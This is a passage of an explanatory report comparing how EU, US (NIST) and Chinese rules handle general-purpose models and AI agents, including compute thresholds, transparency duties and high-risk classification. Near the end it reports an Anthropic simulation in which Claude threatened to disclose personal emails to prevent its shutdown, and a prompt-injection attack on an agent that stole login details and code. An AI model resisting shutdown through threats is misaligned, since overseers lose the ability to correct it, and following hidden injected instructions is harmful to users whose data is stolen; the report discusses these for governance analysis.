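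The result is Chapter V of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which has applied since 2 August 2025. Its six articles regulate models, whereas the high-risk rules regulate systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, with a user interface, instructions and perhaps connections to other software.

A developer must first work out whether it has a general-purpose model. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without people labelling the answers, for example by filling in missing words. The phrase "including where" makes self-supervision an example, so a future model that reached the same generality by another method would still meet the definition. The test is therefore partly functional, even though it appears in the Act's most technology-specific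 chapter.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information and instructions to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

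For the recruitment software firm, the information duty is the most useful. It gives the firm a legal basis for asking what the model can and cannot do, and it requires the company that trained the model to describe the training. It does less about the employer who pastes CVs into a chatbot, because Chapter V regulates the underlying model, while the chatbot's risk class still depends on its intended purpose.

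More duties apply if the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. Article 51 sets the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, above which the Act presumes such a risk. Developers commonly estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need:

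6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would be above it.

A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also change the threshold.

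A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties are the same whether people use the model for hiring, medicine or writing stories.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an authority can check it without deciding what "capable" means. But it measures how much computation went into training a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. Ojanen cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed well with relatively little computing power, as a reason to keep the criteria updatable. Wang and Barocas add that a compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and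 catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot. The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not catch the climate model, but it would miss the misinformation bot, at least if the bot's developer built it on a small model.

### The argument that the chapter broke neutrality

In November 2023, a few weeks before the compromise, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing two tiers of rules for these models. They argued that the approach would violate the Act's technology neutrality, because the Act was meant to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They preferred codes of conduct for developers, with no sanctions at first. DOT Europe and other industry associations made a similar complaint about neutrality that month.

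This correctly described the text. Two companies might sell equally risky recruitment software, one built on a general-purpose model and the other on a model that only ranks CVs, and Chapter V would apply only to the general-purpose model. Ojanen concedes that the chapter and the threshold partly violate neutrality, but replies that a rule should be judged by whether it widens or narrows the law's reach as technology changes. The harms of general-purpose models are not confined to particular uses, so rules about particular uses would have missed some of them. Ojanen thinks the Act "would have been severely outdated" without the chapter.

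To the three governments, neutrality meant that the law should not burden one kind of technology more than another, while Ojanen is mainly concerned with how long a law stays useful. Reed had found in 2007 that people use the same term for both aims. A technology-specific chapter can keep a law useful for longer but burden one technology more than others, so neither side fully answers the other.

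An industry-funded argument from earlier that year shows how flexible the term had become.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wrote in January 2023 that the Act was not neutral because it covered all AI. In the Center's view, only machine-learning systems that nobody can interpret raised new concerns. Ojanen points out that this was a request for a technology-specific law. Critics therefore invoked neutrality both to keep a named technology out of the Act and to limit the Act to a single technology.

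Under the governments' alternative, the law would have regulated only applications, so the recruitment firm would again have had to provide documents about training data it had never seen. Codes of conduct could have filled that gap, but only for as long as developers followed them.

Wang and Barocas are closer to the three governments on the principle. They recommend that regulators generally target the uses and consequences of AI. Generative systems share no common purpose, so a rule covering all of them can refer to little besides technical properties and ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They also warn that companies design around technical criteria. When EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA methods, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry greater risks.

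They still accept technical criteria, but only if neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. There is a reasonable case that the duties above the EU threshold meet these conditions if the concern is help with biological weapons, since a developer can test for that before release and a rule about hiring or credit would never require such a test. The case is weaker for harms that depend mostly on how someone uses a model, such as discrimination in recruitment. For those, Chapter V mainly requires developers to give information to the firms that have the high-risk duties.

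This is compatible with Ojanen's finding that the chapter widened the Act's reach. The Act now covers developers whom the 2021 proposal would have left largely unregulated, but it requires little more than documentation and a copyright policy from most of them.

### What nine policy documents can show

Ojanen examined nine documents that refer to technology neutrality or future-proofness. They were the 2021 proposal and the final Act, a Commission question-and-answer page, a Parliament press release, a draft code of practice for general-purpose models, the joint paper by the three governments, two industry texts and a civil society statement. Ojanen looked at how each organisation described neutrality and what it wanted to use the idea to justify, then assessed the Act against three tests from earlier work on regulation.

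Ojanen judged that the broad definition and the specific chapter both helped with scope. The definition can cover new kinds of system, and the chapter covers models with no single intended purpose. The article therefore questions the common view that neutral laws cover too much and specific laws too little.

The results on anticipating risk were more mixed. Classifying systems by risk is forward-looking, but providers of high-risk systems must address only known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the Act relies heavily on monitoring after release. The Act also leaves much of the detail to standards bodies in which industry has a strong influence. Ojanen worries that companies may have reasons to under-report risks and that political decisions may pass as technical ones. The voluntary draft code of practice for general-purpose models had more anticipatory risk assessment than the Act's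 article on high-risk systems.

For enforcement, the Act created an AI Office within the Commission and several ways to update the rules. Ojanen expects these to help the Act last, but considers it less democratic for officials to change a law without a new parliamentary vote. Like Ohm, Ojanen suggests that technology-specific laws and sunset clauses could return such decisions to legislators.

Ojanen's reading of nine documents is good evidence of how people argued. EU institutions treated "neutral" and "future-proof" almost as synonyms. Industry groups stressed room for innovation, while civil society groups stressed protection of rights. The reading can't show how common these views were, because Ojanen chose documents that used the terms. An organisation that opposed the chapter purely on grounds of cost, for example, would not appear.

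The finding about scope is more secure than the sample suggests, because it rests mainly on comparing the law with and without Chapter V. Anyone can check that the 2021 proposal did not impose duties on a developer merely because its model was general. But the comparison leaves out a technology-neutral alternative. Legislators could have required any supplier of an important component of a high-risk system to give the system's provider the necessary information. That would have helped the recruitment firm without mentioning general-purpose models, though it would not have required tests for dangers outside the high-risk areas.

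The study also cannot show that the chapter works. Ojanen published it in 2025, the year the chapter began to apply, and describes the Act's future-proofness as "merely potential". *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues more pessimistically that nobody can draft future-proof rules in the EU's usual way, because AI develops through emergent properties that cannot be predicted. The 2021 proposal gives that argument some support, since its drafters named generated content but did not foresee a product without a fixed purpose.

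### NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile

NIST's framework needed less revision. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST made it voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". It describes a process for any organisation that develops or uses AI, with no high-risk class and no threshold that triggers duties.

The process has four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and assigning responsibilities. It then *maps* a system's setting, including who could benefit or suffer, *measures* the risks with tests and other evidence, and *manages* them by deciding which to treat first and how. NIST divides the functions into categories and 72 subcategories, each of which states an outcome to achieve. The framework also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness.

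This framework also includes a subcategory, under *map*, for documenting a system's intended purposes and the settings in which people will use it. But the other parts apply whatever the developer writes there. A chatbot developer can write that the product has many purposes, some of them unknown, and continue with the remaining steps.

The drawback is that the outcomes are very general. A hospital that wanted to use a chatbot in 2023 could learn from the framework that it should test the chatbot's reliability, but not how to test a system that gives a different answer each time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI within 270 days. NIST published the Generative AI Profile on the deadline, 26 July 2024, 18 months after the framework. The profile did not change the framework's definition, functions or subcategories.

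The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several concern the content itself:

- confabulation, NIST's term for false statements that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- damage to information integrity, for example through large-scale disinformation
- information or capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

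The others are data privacy, intellectual property, information security, environmental impacts, and harmful bias or homogenisation, which includes outputs becoming too uniform. "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how people relate to a system, such as trusting it too much. "Value chain and component integration" refers to data, models and software from third parties whose quality an organisation can't easily check. The recruitment firm had the same problem, but here it gets advice instead of a legal right to information.

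Just over 200 suggested actions follow. NIST attached each one to a subcategory of the original framework and labelled it with the risks it addresses. Under subcategory 2.5 of *measure*, for example, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before using it, and document the limits of that finding. For a credit-scoring model, an evaluator would compare predictions with known outcomes. For generative AI, one of the profile's actions under the same subcategory, labelled confabulation, is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before release and during later monitoring.

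A law firm could apply this to a research assistant by asking it 200 legal questions and looking up every case it cites. If 15 of the 500 citations in its answers were to cases that did not exist, the rate of invented citations would be 3%. The firm could repeat the test after each update and decide what rate it would accept. This restores some of the clear targets that Wang and Barocas consider missing from tests of generative AI, because a case either exists or it doesn't. The test would not detect errors in how the assistant used real cases, so lawyers would still need to read a sample of the answers.

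The framework's general outcome, "valid and reliable", did not need rewriting, because it describes a good research assistant as well as a good credit score. NIST had to change the method of checking it, but could put the new method in a separate document without reopening the framework. The EU could not have relied on such a supplement, because guidance cannot impose a duty that the law does not contain. NIST did not face that limit, but developers do not have to follow its profile.

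## China's separate rules for each kind of AI, 2021 to 2026

NIST kept one general framework and added a supplement for generative AI, while Chinese regulators have mostly written a new set of binding rules for each kind of AI service that became popular. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has led this work, usually with other ministries. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the rules that preceded the companion rules as "each targeting different forms of AI application". In 2026 regulators also turned to agents, which are harder to fit into this series of rules because much of what they do is not producing content.

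### Scope clauses that depend on an output

| Text | Date | What brings a service under it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | In force 1 March 2022 | Information that algorithms generate, personalise, rank, filter or schedule for users | In force |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media | In force 10 January 2023 | Synthetic text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | In force |
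| Interim measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Content generated for the public in mainland China | In force, still "interim" |
| Measures on labelling | In force 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content from services under the three earlier rules | In force |
| Interim measures on human-like interaction | In force 15 July 2026 | Sustained emotional interaction with a simulated person | In force |
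| Opinions on agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Systems that perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute | Policy document |
| Mandatory standard on agent security | Project approved July 2026 | Agents offered to the public | In drafting |
| Notice on devices with agents | Issued 6 November 2026 | Phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent | Issued |

A regulation from 2000 helps explain why the early clauses concern information. In it, China's State Council defined an internet information service as one that provides information to users over the internet. The later rules on algorithms and deep synthesis apply to services of that kind. The CAC published a draft revision of the regulation in July 2026. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a state television report on the draft, the legal scholar Wang Limei describes agents as one form these services now take.

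The algorithm provisions, issued on 31 December 2021, require providers to tell users that an algorithm is selecting what they see and to let them turn off personalised results. Platforms that use algorithms to assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch and assess its own security.

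Regulators issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The regulators were mainly concerned about deepfakes, but their definition of deep synthesis included text. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. They must also remind users to get a person's consent before altering that person's face or voice.

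These provisions already covered a chatbot's answers, but they contained only a short passage on training data. The generative AI measures of July 2023 added duties to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and improve the quality of the data. If a model produces unlawful content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. The measures do not cover a company that uses a model only internally.

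The labelling measures followed in 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They also require platforms to check uploads for the hidden label.

The rules on human-like services regulate the user's relationship with a service more than its content. They cover services that imitate human traits and communication styles for sustained emotional interaction, but not customer service bots or workplace assistants, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft also excluded companies' in-house tools and products for users abroad. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch. They must do so again when the service reaches one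 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Policy on agents in 2026

The CAC, the industry ministry and China's economic planning commission issued the May 2026 opinions. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinions sort an agent's decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone. They do not assign payments to any of these groups. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over what it does. The opinions call for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors, and for self-assessment and industry self-regulation in areas such as office work and entertainment.

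This definition is based on functions, so it is broader than the earlier ones. But the opinions mostly set out what government bodies should study, support or regulate later. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official described phone assistants and cloud agents as already in large-scale use and said their risks included unauthorised actions.

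In June 2026, China followed with seven national technical standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and call external tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). In July, the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard for agents offered to the public. Writing in China's posts and telecoms newspaper, 宜 (2026, *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*) explains that the danger has spread from what systems output to what they do on their own, and gives the misuse of tools as an example.

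The industry ministry's November notice is more immediate because it works through the licence a device needs to connect to the telephone network. Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device, assess the risk of fraud and report major changes, according to a business newspaper's summary, 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). A state news agency report, 周's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), adds that the ministry wants app developers to declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps. Two days earlier, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent had launched a voluntary pact on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

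### A booking assistant under two of the rules

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to find and pay for the cheapest flight to Chengdu on Friday. The assistant opens an airline's app, buys a ticket and replies with one line of confirmation, without publishing anything.

The generative AI measures probably cover the assistant, because its provider offers it to the public and it generates text for its user, though that text is only the confirmation message, the least risky thing it does. The algorithm provisions clearly apply if the assistant ranks three flights and shows them to the traveller. If it buys the ticket without showing any options, the provider could argue that it gave the user no ranked information. The same problem arises with the warehouse assistant's unseen ranking of suppliers.

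| Duty | Source of the duty | Effect on the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use lawful training data | Generative AI measures | Applies to the model inside it |
| Collect only necessary personal data | Generative AI measures | Applies, and matters because the assistant handles identity and card details |
| Stop and remove unlawful content | Generative AI measures | Has almost nothing to act on |
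| Label generated images and video | Generative AI measures | Has nothing to act on |
| Let users turn off personalised results | Algorithm provisions | Applies if the provisions cover it, but the traveller must then state every preference |
| Avoid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits | Algorithm provisions | Applies if the provider influences the price or the choice of offers |
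| Manage trending lists and front pages | Algorithm provisions | Has nothing to act on |
| Register the algorithm and assess security | Both | Depends on whether the service can influence opinion or mobilise people |

The duty on prices fits best because it concerns the terms of a sale, not the display of information. It is unclear whether the registration duty applies. Regulators have interpreted influence on public opinion broadly for chatbots, but a private ticket purchase has little such influence.

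Neither rule requires the assistant to ask before paying, stay under a spending limit or cancel a mistaken purchase, so the duties they impose don't address those dangers. If the provider's argument about unseen rankings succeeds, the algorithm provisions also don't apply.

The November notice helps if the assistant comes with the phone, since the manufacturer must then test it and assess the fraud risk. The same assistant in a laptop's web browser would not trigger those tests.

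General liability law offers some protection in both cases. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that requires a person harmed by generative AI software to prove the provider was at fault. According to official commentary on the opinion, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care relative to users as a system becomes more autonomous. The court applies a stricter standard to robots. This resembles Ohm's argument that neutral background rules can fill gaps in specific laws. But the traveller would still have to prove fault after losing the money, whereas a duty to ask for confirmation might have prevented the loss.

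### What separate rules gain and cost

Chinese ministries can issue rules quickly because they don't need a vote of the legislature. The CAC published a first draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect about four months later, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply almost two years after the Chinese measures did. China's rules for AI companions took about six and a half months from first draft to entry into force. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* records a draft on 27 December 2025, adoption on 10 April 2026 and entry into force on 15 July.

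A narrow rule can also be precise. The labelling measures specify where a video service must place a label, whereas a general duty to be transparent would leave the service to work that out. Regulators have also saved effort by reusing their administrative tools. The deep synthesis and generative AI rules refer providers back to the algorithm register created in 2022, so a company that has registered one algorithm knows the procedure for the next.

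The rules overlap, so a companion chatbot that also draws pictures can fall under all five binding rules in the series. The first of these, the algorithm provisions, already mentioned algorithms that generate content. The algorithm, deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling rules all address labels for synthetic content. The labelling measures define their scope by referring to the three earlier rules, so a service that none of those three covers has no duty to label under the measures.

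When rules cover only some kinds of chatbot, users can lose other kinds too. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that, shortly before the companion rules took effect, two popular chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced that they would close their custom "agents". These were customised chatbots, many with human-like characters, and could not necessarily act in other software. Qwen planned to disable all user-created agents, although the rules cover only emotional interaction. Doubao described the change as a product adjustment. One plausible explanation is that a platform with a huge number of user-made chatbots can't easily separate the companions from the study aids. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories, according to China Money Network.

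### A general framework with three versions

China also has a broad document closer to NIST's, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It is voluntary and comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an edition from a European standards office in China, dates the first version to 9 September 2024. That version separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. It had no separate category for agents or embodied AI (AI that controls a physical machine), but its section on real-world risks mentioned self-driving cars.

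Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a category for wider consequences, such as effects on employment, and a set of principles for trustworthy AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI. Loss of control is relevant to agents and robots, but it is too general to help much with designing a payment tool or a robot arm.

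The larger change for both came with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. It gives agents and embodied AI their own sections and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The four groups of agent risk suit the booking assistant well:

- identity and permissions, if it pays from an account it had no authority to use
- reasoning and planning, if it misunderstands the request and books the wrong Friday
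- calls to tools, if a tampered service returns a false price
- memory, if someone steals the card details it has stored

The risk groups for embodied AI are sensing errors, physical harm from faulty movement, close contact with people, and failures that spread through a fleet of machines. Separate Chinese standards contain detailed requirements for humanoid robots.

TC260 kept the earlier versions' structure, which classifies risks and then matches them with technical and organisational measures, so it could add the new channels without redefining AI. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes the framework as a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies. That gives companies a reason to follow it, but the traveller still can't rely on it to demand a refund.

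### Whether the rules kept pace

Wen sees the three versions in three years as evidence that China is adapting its governance to a fast-moving technology. The lawyer Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, similarly describes a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. The generative AI measures are the best evidence for this reading. They took effect about two weeks before Baidu opened its chatbot ERNIE Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, so they were in place before most Chinese users could try such a domestic chatbot.

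The record can also be read less favourably, as showing that each rule came after the product it regulates. The face-swapping app Zao became popular in China in 2019, more than three years before the deep synthesis provisions applied. Recommendation algorithms had shaped Chinese news and shopping apps for about a decade before 2022. When the CAC published its opinions on agents, a CAC official said agents were already in wide use.

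Chinese regulators look fast if the clock starts at a rule's first draft, but often late if it starts at the first popular product. It is more useful to ask how well existing rules covered new systems in the meantime. They covered new kinds of content fairly well, because the deep synthesis provisions already listed text before chatbots became popular, but they covered systems that act much less. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that a draft standard on agents' contact with external tools would extend Chinese governance beyond content moderation and training data.

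The planned mandatory standard could make some of that guidance binding, but it covers only agents offered to the public. It would still not apply to a company that builds a purchasing agent for its own warehouse.

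## Agents under the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Chinese regulators have written separate documents for agents, while the European Commission has relied on the AI Act's general definitions, which it describes on a help page as "sufficient to cover AI agents". Negotiators settled the Act's main content in December 2023, before systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction were widely used, and did not give agents their own category. On the same help page, the Commission calls its views preliminary and leaves open whether its AI Office will need a separate strategy for agents.

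Legal scholars mostly accept that the Act's definitions cover agents. They disagree about whether the resulting duties make sense for a system that uses several tools, depends on several companies' software and chooses its own next step.

### From the model to the high-risk duties

An agent usually consists of a general-purpose model and the system built around it. The Act regulates the two separately, and Nannini and colleagues point out that they may come from different companies with different duties.

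| Part of the Act | What brings an agent under it | Who has the duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation, for example | Provider and deployer | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The model inside the agent can do many different tasks | The model's provider | August 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | Training above the compute threshold, or designation by the Commission | The model's provider | August 2025 |
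| Transparency | The agent interacts with people or generates content | Mostly the agent's provider | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | A purpose listed in Annex III, or a safety role in certain regulated products | Mostly the agent's provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The prohibitions apply whatever the agent's purpose. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require providers to build in safeguards. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its aims. If a sales agent learned by trial and error to frighten pensioners into buying more insurance, its provider could be in breach even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

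The Commission confirms that autonomy and access to tools can be decisive when it considers designating a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Both factors appear in point (e) of Annex XIII, whose other criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users.

The Act rarely refers to tool use so directly, but designation puts duties only on the model's provider. When the warehouse's technicians connected their assistant to the purchasing software, they changed what the assistant could do but not the model's general abilities, so the Commission would have had little reason to reassess the model.

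### Agentic use in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission points to four parts of that chapter that deal with agents:

- The capabilities that providers should examine include operating autonomously and planning over long periods.
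- Other sources of risk include access to tools, the degree of human oversight and interaction with other AI systems.
- Evaluators should test a model with the kinds of tools and supporting software that it may have in use.
- The suggested safeguards include techniques that help agents interact safely, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents.

A provider can't rely only on a model's answers to single questions. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest a test in which an agent manages customer requests over a long period while conditions change, and evaluators watch for actions that nobody intended. The provider must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and restrict or withhold the model if it isn't. Every provider under the code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks;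 harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider these model-level duties the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. But they find the safeguards better suited to a single harmful request than to an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy over many steps. Outside evaluations happen only at set intervals, so they can overlook misuse that develops over a long period.

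The chapter also covers only the most capable models and focuses on large-scale harm. An agent that unfairly rejects job applicants at one company would not normally pose a systemic risk, so any protection in the Act has to come from the rules on systems.

### Disclosure when an agent contacts a person

Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) have a long paragraph on agents and mention them in several examples. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) also notes "specific wording directed at AI agents" in the final version. Some trade-press coverage has claimed that the EU's transparency documents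 leave agents out, which is wrong about the guidelines.

The duty covers an agent that can interact with its user or anyone else while it makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates contracts or buys things. Under the guidelines, the agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. For example, an email from an agent could carry an AI label at the top. The agent should also identify itself to its user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. Background exchanges between agents are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

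A provider often can't know in advance whom an agent will contact. In that case, the Commission expects the provider to design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The duty suits systems that gain new channels because it depends on contact with people, whether for a restaurant booking or a job interview. If an update lets the agent make telephone calls, its provider must add a spoken disclosure, but nobody has to reclassify the agent.

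Some of this has a less secure legal basis. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention the person behind the agent. The guidelines go further than the article here, and they are not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines become applicable only on formal adoption, after translation into all the EU's languages. The duty in Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

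### Several tools and several suppliers

The high-risk duties are harder to apply to agents. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general office agent. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and a third supplies the email and calendar software. The employer's IT staff later connect a document-search tool from a fourth company.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its documents. The agent's supplier advertises it for "everyday office work", which leaves its intended purpose unclear. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) nonetheless reasons that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its purpose, and so may take on a provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use.

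The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) also start from those documents. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's own examples promoted such a use.

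A supplier may therefore be selling a high-risk system even if it never mentions hiring. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms can either prohibit sensitive uses in the contract and block them technically, or design the platform to meet the strictest duties that a foreseeable use would bring.

A supplier could not avoid these duties by dividing the work among several tools. In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission treats linked AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it expressly applies this rule to agents. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as scheduling interviews. A scheduling tool would lose that exemption if it were part of an agent that also chose whom to interview.

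Another paragraph of the draft is even stricter. Read literally, it denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system that falls within an Annex III use, even a component that does not influence the decision. Elsewhere, the draft keeps the exemption for genuinely separable functions. The stricter paragraph also cites the wrong paragraph for its explanation, so its wording may be a drafting error.

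Providers of high-risk systems must also assess **reasonably foreseeable misuse**, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. *Mind The Gap* argues that this assessment does not work for agents, because an agent generates its own steps and the developer cannot foresee them.

A provider cannot foresee each step an agent will take, but it can foresee types of failure. For example, an agent that reads websites and has access to private files may follow instructions an attacker has hidden on a page. Gardhouse and colleagues describe such an attack on Google's Antigravity agent, in which login details and code were stolen. The office agent's supplier can test for such attacks through the email software, but it may not know about the search tool the employer added.

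Some harms arise when several companies' systems interact. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which research found had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. The Act's risk-management duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider that sees only its own algorithm may be able to do little about collusion.

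**Human oversight** must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. An overseer cannot usefully approve every step if the agent opens hundreds of files an hour. Nannini and colleagues propose setting the level of oversight for each action. A provider would list the agent's possible actions and group them by type of decision. While the agent ran, software would choose the type of oversight for each action, taking account of the model's confidence and who could be affected. The office agent might file an invoice alone but wait for approval before cancelling a contract.

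They also want the limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model. If an agent's account lacks permission to delete files, the model cannot delete them through that account, even if it fails to follow an instruction not to.

Oversight is even harder if the agent acts against its overseers. In a simulation by Anthropic, Claude read a company's emails and learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. The stop button that Article 14 requires would still have worked, but the threat would have given the managers a reason not to use it.

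A **substantial modification** is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. These rules are fairly clear for software that changes only when someone releases a new version. But an agent can also change because it stores memories of past tasks, because the model's provider updates the model, or because a search tool starts to return different results.

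Nannini and colleagues call such changes in behaviour "runtime behavioral drift" and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider can document and test the changes it expects from the agent's memory, but it cannot plan in the same way for an unannounced change to another company's model.

The Commission has a separate, non-binding test for general-purpose models. A company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Connecting the model to a payment service uses no training compute, so it can never reach that threshold.

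The employer, as the deployer, decides which tools the office agent can use and what permissions it has. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that deployers have this much control when, in their view, their only duties that bear on performance are monitoring and logging. This somewhat understates the Act's requirements, because deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. However, none of these duties apply to deployers of agents that aren't high-risk.

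### An office agent that rejects job applicants

An HR manager now gives the same agent 300 job applications. The agent must rank the applicants, pass the best ten to the manager and email rejections to the other 290. The supplier did not sell the agent for hiring.

The task clearly falls within Annex III, which covers AI for recruiting and selecting people. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts ranking as evaluation and requires only that the ranking appreciably influence the decision. The manager's review of the ten best applicants doesn't change this, because human involvement does not alter a system's purpose. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply either, because the agent assesses people's suitability from their personal data. This is profiling, and the Act never exempts a system in an Annex III use that profiles people.

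The emails would be less of a problem on their own, since the draft lists software that sends personalised emails to acknowledge applications as an example of an exempt system. But a rejection email puts the agent's ranking into effect, and the Commission would assess the ranking and the email together.

Whether the agent itself is high-risk, and who its provider is, depends on what the supplier's documents contain.

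| The supplier's documents | High-risk as sold, under the draft? | Provider for the hiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Present the agent as suitable for any office work, with no consistent limits | Yes | The supplier |
| Exclude hiring in the terms of service, but show CV screening in a demonstration | Yes | The supplier |
| Clearly exclude hiring throughout | No | Probably the employer |

The last case is the least certain. An employer that sets up a permanent hiring workflow would probably change the agent's intended purpose and so become its provider under Article 25. A single instruction from one manager is harder to classify because it could instead count as misuse of a system whose purpose has not changed. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

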